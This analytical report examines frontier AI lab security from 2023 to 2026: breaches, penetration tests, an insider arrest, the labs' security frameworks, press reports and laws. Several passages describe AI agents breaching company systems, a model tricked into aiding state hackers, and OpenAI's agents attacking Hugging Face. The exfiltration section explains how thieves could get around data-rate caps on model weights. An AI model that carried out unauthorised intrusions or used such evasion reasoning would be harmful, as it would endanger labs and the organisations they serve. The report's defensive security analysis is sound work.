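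Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, puts Hacktron's spending on AI models at under $3,000 for a whole campaign against several companies, including OpenAI. The figure excludes the pay of three skilled people, but three people working for three days is still less effort than the several weeks of one professional's time that a lab at SL2 should withstand. On this one route, OpenAI's code did not have SL2 protection in July 2026. Hacktron never approached the model weights, so the test does not show how secure they were. The researchers also did not find out whether they could have copied a large amount of code before somebody noticed.

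Trent thinks the headlines gave the AI model too much credit. People chose the target, found the flaw in the login system and decided when to stop. He argues that a competent security programme would have kept logins for a public forum separate from logins that give access to internal code. This criticism is fair, and it makes the case look worse for OpenAI, because an attacker who got into the forum by any other means could have used the same mistake.

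The flaw in the forum software supports the "startup" comparison less well, because much of the technology industry was exposed in the same way as OpenAI. The flaw came from an image-processing component whose developers had published a fix about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted it. Hacktron's campaign found related weaknesses at Slack, Meta and Salesforce, all large, long-established companies with big security teams.

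### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

The security startup Cathedral announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion in which Cathedral had reached some customers' contact and account details, but said that the agents had not obtained model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

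The two companies agree that the agents got in but disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic has a point, since access to a sales database is very different from access to a model's weights. But an intelligence service would have some uses for such systems. Salary records could help it choose which employees to approach with a job offer or a bribe, and the 2023 breach at OpenAI showed that staff may discuss technical designs in internal messages. There is no public evidence that the messages Cathedral reached contained such discussions.

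Both testers sell security services, so a spectacular break-in is good advertising for them. On 2 November, a few days after the news about Anthropic, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. The announcement quoted Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for "setting an important example". On 6 November OpenAI announced similar work with Hacktron, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

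OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed the access, so neither testing firm invented its break-in. The testing firms' commercial interest in making the intrusions sound serious matters more for the disputed parts, such as how much further the testers could have gone. OpenAI and Anthropic, in turn, have an interest in making each intrusion sound small. An independent investigator with access to the logs could settle such questions, but no such investigation of either case is public.

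### The arrest at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the company's executives. TechSpot reported the arrest and OpenAI's statement that it had seen no sign of access to model weights in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). In November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

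The accusation is untested, and nobody has publicly shown that the engineer worked for a foreign government, so the case is not yet evidence of espionage. If prosecutors prove the accusation, the case will be an example of an insider threat that controls on weights and code would do little to prevent. A hidden microphone can pick up plans and perhaps technical ideas, but it can't copy a model. The Google employee whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited in 2024 was also an insider, but the accusation against him concerned files.

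### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who got in | What they reached | What they did not reach, as far as is public | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee forum, early 2023 | A hacker whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual | Staff discussions of AI designs | Systems that store and build models | Two people told the New York Times in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | A Discord group that included a contractor | Use of a restricted model | Weights; Anthropic's own systems | The group told Bloomberg |
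| Supply-chain attack on OpenAI, May 2026 | The hacking group TeamPCP | Two devices; credentials in some code repositories | Customer data; weights | OpenAI announced it and asked Mac users to update |
| Hacktron's test of OpenAI, July 2026 | Three security researchers | Employee accounts; an internal code repository | Weights | Hacktron published a report |
| Cathedral's test of Anthropic, October 2026 | A security startup's AI agents | Sales, personnel and IT systems | Weights; source code | Cathedral announced it |
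| OpenAI conference room, October 2026 | An engineer, who denies the charge | Allegedly, executives' conversations | Weights | The arrest |

The four cases from April to October 2026 that involved actual entry or use all began outside the labs' own core systems, with a vendor, a free software component, forum software or another third-party product. A lab can guard its own servers well and still depend on hundreds of suppliers that don't guard theirs. The cases therefore support a limited version of Aschenbrenner's first claim: people with modest means could reach the business systems of two leading labs, and some of the code of one of them, by routes that also work against many ordinary technology companies.

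None of the cases is publicly known to involve the theft of a frontier model's weights or a Chinese state intruder. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises Anthropic's own report on the closest case, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers pretended to be a cybersecurity company to trick Claude into helping them attack about thirty organisations. The hackers got into some of them. This shows that Chinese state hackers are interested in what American models can do, but they misused a service that Anthropic sells rather than breaking into Anthropic itself.

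### Why a clean record would prove little

The absence of a Chinese spy from the table is little reassurance, because such spies don't usually become publicly known. A break-in becomes public only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. Both are least likely for a skilled state operation, which fits what RAND's experts said about the state attacks they knew of.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese intelligence carried out ten successful intrusions into frontier labs, and that each had a 2 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none of the ten would be public is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there had been ten such intrusions or none should, after learning that no case is public, lower the probability of the ten intrusions only from 50 percent to about 45 percent (0.82 ÷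 1.82). If each intrusion instead had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would stay hidden would be about one in a thousand, so the lack of public cases would be strong evidence that the intrusions had not happened.

Nobody knows what share of breaches at frontier labs become public, but the known cases suggest that it is low. Most of them became public because somebody other than the lab chose to disclose them. Two anonymous sources revealed the 2023 breach, the Discord group went to a journalist, and the two testing firms publicised their own work. TeamPCP's supply-chain attack was already public because it had hit many companies at once. A Chinese intelligence officer would not want to disclose a breach and would try to avoid such a conspicuous attack.

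Detection also looks weak. Hacktron says, and Trent repeats, that only the online shopping company Shopify noticed anything during the campaign, although the researchers sent thousands of malformed images and crashed the software that processes them. This implies that OpenAI did not notice. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, the company took a week to learn what they had done. Monitoring AI agents differs from spotting a foreign intruder, but the delay suggests that OpenAI had a limited view of activity on its own systems in the summer of 2026.

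It is also unclear whether anyone found Hacktron's route before Hacktron did. The fix for the faulty component had been public for about a year, and anyone who studied it could have found the weakness. When Wright asked OpenAI whether others had used the same route, the company did not immediately respond. Trent says someone who wanted to copy the code would have paid far more than $6,500 for a way in. If a researcher sold such a route to a government instead of reporting it, the sale would not appear in the public record.

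The record is also skewed in the other direction, because testers publish their successes and rarely write about the companies that kept them out. Hacktron had been looking for flaws at frontier AI companies for some time before July, and it has not published a count of failed attempts. The two successful tests therefore show that entry was possible, but not how often a similar attempt would succeed.

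Neither bias justifies guessing about what is missing. The possibility of hidden intrusions is not evidence that they happened, and treating a lack of reported intrusions as a sign of successful spying makes the theory impossible to refute. The breach record gives some evidence of how hard the labs were to enter, but very little about whether Chinese intelligence did so.

### Why the 2026 tests say little about 2024

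Supporters of Aschenbrenner might argue that the tests prove him right. Three people got into OpenAI's internal code in three days, even though the company had had two years to improve its security since he published the essays. On this view, OpenAI must have been even easier to break into in 2024.

Attackers also improved, which weakens this argument. In Hacktron's own work, Claude Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions, and Opus 5 solved the same problem within hours of its release. This suggests that the models of 2024, which were far weaker at such work, would have been of little help to the same three people. Joshua Saxe, a security executive who read Hacktron's report, said that until the previous year only a few thousand experts in the world could find flaws of this kind, and that AI agents are now giving that ability to people with less skill. 张 also cites the security firm ThreatDown,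 which found criminals selling access to similar AI-enhanced accounts for as little as $800.

The labs had changed too. Hacktron's path ran through a coding agent that OpenAI launched in 2025, so that exact path did not exist when Aschenbrenner was writing. It is not publicly known whether the mistake in the login system dated back to 2024. A larger company with more products and suppliers has more places to attack, so OpenAI could have become easier to enter in some respects while it improved in others.

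The objection is weaker when the attacker is a state. Chinese intelligence did not need Claude in 2024 if it could assign some of the world's few thousand experts to the job. Cheap AI tools help a small team more than they help a state agency. A break-in by a small team in 2026 may therefore give a rough idea of what a capable state could have managed earlier against similar defences, but the tests do not show whether the defences were similar.

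The Mythos case depended less on better tools, since the group used a contractor's access and a good guess. People could have done the same in 2024 if a lab had left a similar opening. But the case involved a vendor's systems in 2026, and nobody has shown that the same opening existed in 2024.

The 2023 forum breach is stronger evidence about the period Aschenbrenner described than all the later cases together. It happened before labs or hackers had strong AI agents, it involved technical secrets, and by OpenAI's own account the intruder was an ordinary individual. But it is a single incident at one company, known mainly from two anonymous sources.

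## What the companies' own documents say about their security

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites a lab's own document as evidence of weak security. He writes of Google DeepMind, "They admit to being at level 0", on a scale that runs up to 4, and describes level 0 as "only the most banal and basic measures". His source is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, which the company released on 17 May 2024, a few weeks before the essays. He thought Google probably had the best security of any lab, so such an admission would suggest that security at the other labs was weak too.

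### Whether Google DeepMind admitted to level 0

The framework sets out how Google would handle models that could do severe harm, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. One table lists five levels of protection against theft of model weights, and Google gave four of them an approximate equivalent on RAND's scale. The last column of the table below adds the attackers that Aschenbrenner matched to each level.

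| Level | Google's name for it | Main measures | RAND equivalent, according to Google | Attacker, according to Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | Multifactor authentication, basic access control, secure software development, red-team tests | None given | None |
| 1 | Controlled access | Locked-down storage; limited access to the most valuable models | SL3 | Cybercriminals and well-funded terrorists (at about 1.5) |
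| 2 | Lockdown of unilateral access | Almost nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone | SL3 to SL4 | None |
| 3 | High-trust developer environments | Access only from hardened workstations with extra logging | SL4 | North Korea and similar states |
| 4 | Advanced protection | Weights generally out of human reach, on specialised hardware | SL5 | Priority operations by the most capable states |

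Google doesn't state in the document which level it had reached. It defines level 0 and labels it "Status quo", and Aschenbrenner inferred from that label that Google was admitting to being at level 0.

The inference is reasonable. A similar table, on safeguards for released models, also begins with a "Status quo" level, of safety training and filters that Google's models already had. Level 2 of the security table consists of "changes" to Google's tools that would stop most staff from reaching raw weights on their own, which suggests that some of them still could in May 2024. Google also expected that implementing the framework would take until early 2025.

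But "status quo" could instead mean normal industry practice, since Google describes the level 0 measures as "industry standard". A company can exceed that standard in places. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) later said that some of Google's practices might exceed the levels it recommended. The 2024 framework therefore implies, but does not state, that Google had not fully reached level 1.

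A plain admission would also have proved less than Aschenbrenner suggests, because the step from level 0 to level 1 is large. Google matched level 1 to SL3, so labs at SL1 and SL2 would both be at level 0. Red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers, also go beyond the most basic measures. The framework is fair evidence that Google, perhaps the lab with the best security, was not ready for organised criminals or a dishonest employee, but it does not show that Google was as easy to steal from as a random startup.

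Aschenbrenner's conversion between the two scales is mostly accurate. He says in a footnote that he used Google's own RAND equivalents. By those, protection against cybercriminals should require level 1, so his figure of about 1.5 is slightly too strict. His level 4 for the most capable states matches SL5 well, as does his remark that level 4 would give a lab only "a shot" at defending itself.

The table covers only weights, however. Google did not rate its protection of algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner considered the more urgent problem.

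### Google's framework after 2024

In version 2.0 of the framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its own scale with RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could do all of that research at a competitive cost. SL2 is below level 1 of the 2024 table, so the minimum Google recommended for a model that could help cause mass casualties would have counted as level 0 a year earlier.

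Google chose SL2 because the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be good at stealing it. Google was considering who would become dangerous with the model, and gave little weight to a Chinese lab that wants to catch up with it commercially or a government that wants the model for its own hackers.

Google also weakened its promise to stop work. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model neared a dangerous threshold before the right protection was ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps to keep the model below the threshold. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added a provision that lets Google accept security below its recommended level if, for example, that security matches what other companies give similar models.

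The most recent change went in the other direction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) replaced SL2 with "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. The plus stands for extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It may include a team that watches for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

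That standard still does not cover attacks by states. Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that is very good at hacking, but it expects society to adapt and automated defences to improve. It concludes that the harm stronger security would do to innovation is probably not justified. SL4, the RAND level for defending against routine operations by leading state agencies, applies only once a model can replace any of Google's teams that work on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google adds that the whole industry would have to adopt SL4 at that point. That point is close to the situation Aschenbrenner feared most, and he wanted companies to start preparing for it years earlier.

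The condition for SL3 also became harder to meet. Version 2.0 recommended SL3 for a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Under version 3.1, the model must already have been used this way, and the example is gone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, so by Google's own assessment the SL3 recommendation probably did not yet apply.

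These are recommended minimums. Google says its security may often exceed them, but does not say what level it has reached. It also says its infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, but does not say who the testers are or what they found. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the stronger standard in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but objected that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

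### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the third level is meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. Anthropic first applied this level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed this protection, but could not rule out that it did.

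The security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether through new hacking techniques or through an employee they control. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with resources close to a state's. The standard covers insiders who cannot get into the systems that handle model weights, but not those who have such access or can request it.

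ASL-3 is therefore not the same as RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to stop an employee with access. If a Chinese company bribed an engineer who works with Anthropic's weights, that would be corporate espionage, which ASL-3 covers, but through an insider it does not cover. An operation by the Ministry of State Security against Anthropic would clearly be outside ASL-3.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, introduced the exclusion of insiders with access. The previous version had listed employees among the attackers to stop, without this distinction. Anthropic may have been making its promise more realistic, since people who work with weights every day are very hard to guard against, but the change also made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic activated it. Saunders testified that hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could have got past access controls,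 so the exclusion matters in practice.

Anthropic left out states for a reason similar to Google's. It expected testing to confirm that models at this level would not greatly increase a state's ability to do harm. That may be right about biological weapons, but Aschenbrenner was worried that a rival would skip years of research by stealing a model.

When Anthropic activated the standard, it described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. Its policy also called for independent audits and tests by expert hackers, but the findings were to go to Anthropic's management. An outsider could check that the company had made these promises, but not how well the controls worked.

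Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, reorganised the policy around a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, with notes on the ASLs in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure. It also provides for outside review of the risk reports, but only under certain conditions.

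GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises the roadmap and the reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that both still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints instead of retaining commitments it won't follow. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### OpenAI's documents

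A month before the essays came out, OpenAI published a post about the infrastructure that advanced AI would need. The company called on the industry to develop six security measures, including chips that can keep weights encrypted until they are used, stronger isolation between networks and security audits designed for AI. It also acknowledged that sophisticated attackers were pursuing AI technology. Calling for these measures was a partial admission that existing protection would not be enough, but the post did not describe how well OpenAI was protecting its own weights at the time.

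OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field. It describes general practices, such as limited access and several layers of defence, and calls for regular checks by outside auditors. But it does not use RAND's security levels or say which attackers these practices should stop. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

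OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* lists more of the company's defences, including access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. The list appears in a section on preventing people from misusing OpenAI's models, and the company does not explain which measures protect the weights. OpenAI had hired expert testers to attack its safeguards as a determined and well-resourced opponent would, but the post contains no results.

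| Document | Attackers to stop | Attackers left out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework, version 3.1 (2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Leading state agencies, until models can automate AI research | Penetration tests by unnamed testers |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, policy version 2.2 (2025) | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking, insiders without access to weights | Targeted state operations; insiders with access to weights | Independent tests, with findings for management |
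| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and December post (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Outside auditors and expert testers |

Google and OpenAI both allow themselves to lower their security if competitors do less, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Google defends such conditions by calling security a collective-action problem, since one lab's effort to protect a dangerous model achieves much less if another lab loses an equally dangerous one.

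Aschenbrenner similarly writes that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt a single lab in competition, but that the country would gain if every lab accepted it. He concludes that all the labs should tighten their security immediately. The companies' conditions could have the opposite effect, because if every lab may settle for matching the others, none of them has to improve first.

### Why a limit on outgoing data protects weights but not ideas

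One of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief would need about 44 hours to copy it out at 100 megabits per second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower speed gives security staff half a year to notice the traffic, and the lab may well have released a better model by then.

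Ordinary use of a model needs much less bandwidth. A page of text is about 3 kilobytes, so a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry around 40 pages of answers per second. A service with millions of users needs a far higher bandwidth limit, but a lab can set a strict one for research systems that hold weights and serve no customers.

A thief can partly get around the cap. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes makes the model somewhat less accurate, but cuts the 185 days to about 46 and the 44 hours to about 11. A thief might also use several routes out of the network at once. Someone with enough authority could raise the cap, and someone inside the data centre could carry out a disk. The cap therefore has to be combined with other controls, such as alarms and a rule that two people must approve any change.

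None of these measures does much to protect algorithmic secrets. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart pointed out that such a secret can be just a couple of lines of code. At 200 bytes, those lines would pass through the 1-megabit-per-second limit in less than two thousandths of a second, and a 50-page technical report would take a little over a second.

Small files can leave a company unnoticed. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, the Google employee accused of stealing the company's AI code pasted material into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. An engineer can also reveal a method without a network, by explaining it to a friend over dinner. Only controls on people can reduce that risk, such as telling fewer employees about the method, checking their backgrounds and making them want to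 keep it secret.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must define which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also track where it stores unreleased model weights, encrypt them and screen the staff who can access them. The code does not clearly require protection against a state such as China, though companies must also consider other attackers they expect to face.

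Google's "Security Level 2+" covers nearly the same attackers as the code and includes some similar suggested measures, such as background checks and searches for tampered training data. The code may therefore have contributed to the higher standard of April 2026. The GovAI reviewer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google appears to use its existing framework.

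California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by describing modest defences accurately. The company may also remove details from the published version to protect its trade secrets or security.

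SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If Chinese intelligence copied a model and used it for research, the company would not have to report the theft under this provision. The law is therefore unlikely to fill the gap in the public record of breaches.

### Outside ratings

Most public ratings of the labs assess their documents without inspecting their systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four more joined later. A company can publish a policy without following it, so the count shows only how common such policies have become.

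The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded the companies' safety efforts in the summer of 2025. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, based on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. These grades cover much more than security, and the institute did not separately grade how well each company protects its weights.

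Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about forty people from across the industry who want American labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were still far behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published its level.

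Her work gives her more contact with the labs than most outsiders have, and she has little reason to flatter them because she campaigns for stronger security. If she was right, most frontier labs had better than "startup-grade" security by mid-2025, though most still could not have been expected to stop a state. She did not estimate how secure they were a year earlier, when Aschenbrenner was writing.

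### How much a company's word is worth

A company has little to gain from admitting that it cannot stop a certain attacker, and the admission may worry customers and investors. Anthropic's exclusion of targeted state attacks is therefore strong evidence that in May 2025 it was not prepared to promise protection against Chinese intelligence. It is weaker evidence that such an attack would have succeeded, because a company's security can be better than it promises. Google's 2024 table deserves less weight than Anthropic's statement because Google never said which level it had reached.

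SB 53 slightly changes these incentives by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. Companies now have a legal reason to promise less than they can deliver, so a cautious promise written after 2025 may partly reflect legal advice. The prohibition also makes a company's specific claim that it follows its framework a little more trustworthy than before.

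A company's list of its security controls deserves less trust than an admission of weakness. In December 2025, OpenAI named access controls and monitoring among its defences. Seven months later, Hacktron still reached OpenAI's internal code. The list may have been accurate, but it didn't show whether the controls covered every way in.

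## What the press reported about security changes after 2024

In July 2025 the Financial Times described OpenAI's defences in more detail than the company's own documents do. Its sources were several unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). They described restrictions on employees as well as on computers. The restrictions on employees matter because limiting outgoing data does little to protect algorithmic secrets.

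### OpenAI's overhaul

Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to divide its most sensitive research into closed projects, a policy known inside the company as "information tenting". Only people in a project's "tent" could see the work, and they had to confirm that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing it. The article's example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name "Strawberry". Staff could discuss it in open office areas only if they were sure that their colleagues belonged to the project. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the tent covered work on one of the methods that Aschenbrenner most wanted labs to keep secret.

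OpenAI also adopted a "deny-by-default egress policy", under which its systems can't connect to the internet unless someone has approved the connection. On an ordinary company network, a program can usually reach any outside address that nobody has blocked. OpenAI's policy would stop malware from sending a stolen file to an unfamiliar server, though a thief could still try to misuse an approved connection.

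The company goes further with some systems and air-gaps them. Cryptopolitan writes that OpenAI keeps much of its proprietary technology offline, while McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, says this only of the most sensitive technology. Either way, the air gap cannot cover the copies of the weights used to run ChatGPT, because their servers have to accept questions from outside.

The sources also described fingerprint scanners on certain rooms in the San Francisco office, stronger security at data centres, larger security teams and stricter vetting of staff. It is unclear whether OpenAI repeats the vetting after hiring or applies it to existing staff.

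An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, and denied that it was reacting to a specific breach. In that reply, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the reported tents, scanners or offline computers. The defences that OpenAI later listed in its December 2025 post broadly match the sources' account.

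In November 2026 the Financial Times published a second article on the subject, this time citing a person familiar with OpenAI's plans. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the article as saying that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and separates private meeting rooms from public ones, with different access rules. The second article makes the first more credible, although the newspaper may have spoken to some of the same people for both.

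### The appointments of Nakasone and Stuckey

OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had joined its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. A director can demand explanations from executives and assess them, but does not decide who can open which files. The appointment therefore shows that the board wanted expertise on state hackers, but reveals very little about daily security practice. It may have mattered most for employee complaints, because after June 2024 the board had at least one member well able to assess a memo like Aschenbrenner's.

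OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer in October 2024. He had held the same post at Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of military and government work. He was to share the job with Matt Knight, whom OpenAI had promoted to it a month earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). By July 2025 Knight was vice president of security products and was working on ways to use OpenAI's models for cyber defence, which suggests that Stuckey had taken over most of the work of protecting the company itself. Stuckey's job is much closer to daily practice than Nakasone's, and a security chief can introduce tents and rules for outgoing connections, so his hiring is better evidence of change. But it does not show how large his budget was, or whether he could overrule a research team that was in a hurry.

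OpenAI kept hiring people with this kind of background. Constantin reports that in August 2025 the company appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security, and that it has also hired from the CIA.

### Reports about the other labs

Anthropic has also hired people for counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that the company made 9 such hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. Nearly 60 percent of the 56 hires came in 2026, so Anthropic had much less of this capacity when Aschenbrenner was writing, or even a year later. The figures count hires, not current staff, and don't show how much access the new people have to the research teams they are supposed to protect.

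According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own employees. The company told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, it wrote that people had already sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join, though companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

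Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These rules limit physical access to the lab, but they do not show who can read its files from elsewhere in the company.

The press has not published comparable reports of new vetting or restrictions on staff at Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI. Google's published framework mentions background checks, but nobody outside the company has described how it carries them out. The lack of reports is not a sign of weak security at either lab, since journalists may have had fewer sources there.

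### Which of the essay's complaints the labs have dealt with

Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 about weak background checks, few internal barriers, secrets on commercial online services, and Chinese companies trying to recruit the labs' researchers. The table compares these complaints with what the press and the companies have since reported. There is too little information to grade the other labs.

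| Weakness in the essay | Main reported response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Stricter vetting; monitoring of insiders | Partly addressed | Partly addressed |
| Compartmentalisation | Tents; separate stores for sensitive code | Partly addressed | Unknown |
| Network controls | At OpenAI, offline systems and approved connections only; at Anthropic, a cap on data leaving the systems that hold weights | Partly addressed | Partly addressed for weights, unknown for secrets |
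| Recruitment by rivals | None aimed at it directly | Unknown | Unknown |

*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, a Washington Post article by Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), reports that the engineer whom US prosecutors accuse of bugging a conference room at OpenAI joined the company in 2025, the year the Financial Times reported stricter vetting. He had lived in the United States for more than a decade, had worked at Meta and held a green card. He has pleaded not guilty. Even if the charge is true, a good check when he was hired might have found nothing, because a foreign government can approach someone who already has the job. That is presumably why Anthropic also hires people to watch for this among existing staff.

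The evidence on compartmentalisation is mixed. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. If so, an employee kept out of a project's conversations might still have learned something about it from the code. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one contains neither model weights nor all of its code.

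Both accounts can be true, since the tents may protect a handful of projects well while much useful engineering knowledge stays open to most of the technical staff. AI has also made this arrangement riskier. AsiaOne reports that the repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred attackers, but an AI agent can now search it. Similarly, prosecutors in the bugging case allege in a court filing that the engineer used an AI tool for employees to find internal material about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

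Stated network controls have improved, but Hacktron's researchers still reached internal code through an employee's account in July 2026. A rule against unapproved outgoing connections does little to protect code stored on an outside service that employees are supposed to use. Reuters' five sources said OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which is close to what Aschenbrenner described. One of those sources and OpenAI both said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

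Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks much remains undone. She told the Financial Times in December 2026 that better protection would require both companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The newspaper's sources had described the same measures at OpenAI 17 months earlier. Either those measures covered too few systems, which seems more likely, or the company relaxed them.

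Recruitment is the hardest of the four to grade. Tents should reduce what a departing researcher can pass on, because they limit which methods each researcher learns. But rivals most want to hire the people inside the tents, and no report describes a measure to keep them. AsiaOne reports that the engineer in the bugging case was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

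### Whether the essay caused the changes

Based on timing alone, Aschenbrenner's essay could have caused OpenAI's security changes. The Financial Times dated their start to 2024, and McKay places it in the summer, just after the essay came out in June. But none of the people quoted about the overhaul credits Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI had publicly rejected his description of its security.

Some of the tightening probably came before the essays. In early July 2024, the New York Times article reprinted in The Star described OpenAI and Anthropic as "already locking down" their technical operations. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board less than two weeks after the essays appeared, and a company would rarely find, vet and appoint a director that quickly.

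Reuters' sources said OpenAI staff had also been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily, which is nearly the charge Aschenbrenner later made in public. Reuters' five sources are anonymous and may include critics who have already spoken under their own names, so they may not be five additional witnesses. If Aschenbrenner did influence OpenAI, his 2023 memo to the board may have had as much effect as his essay.

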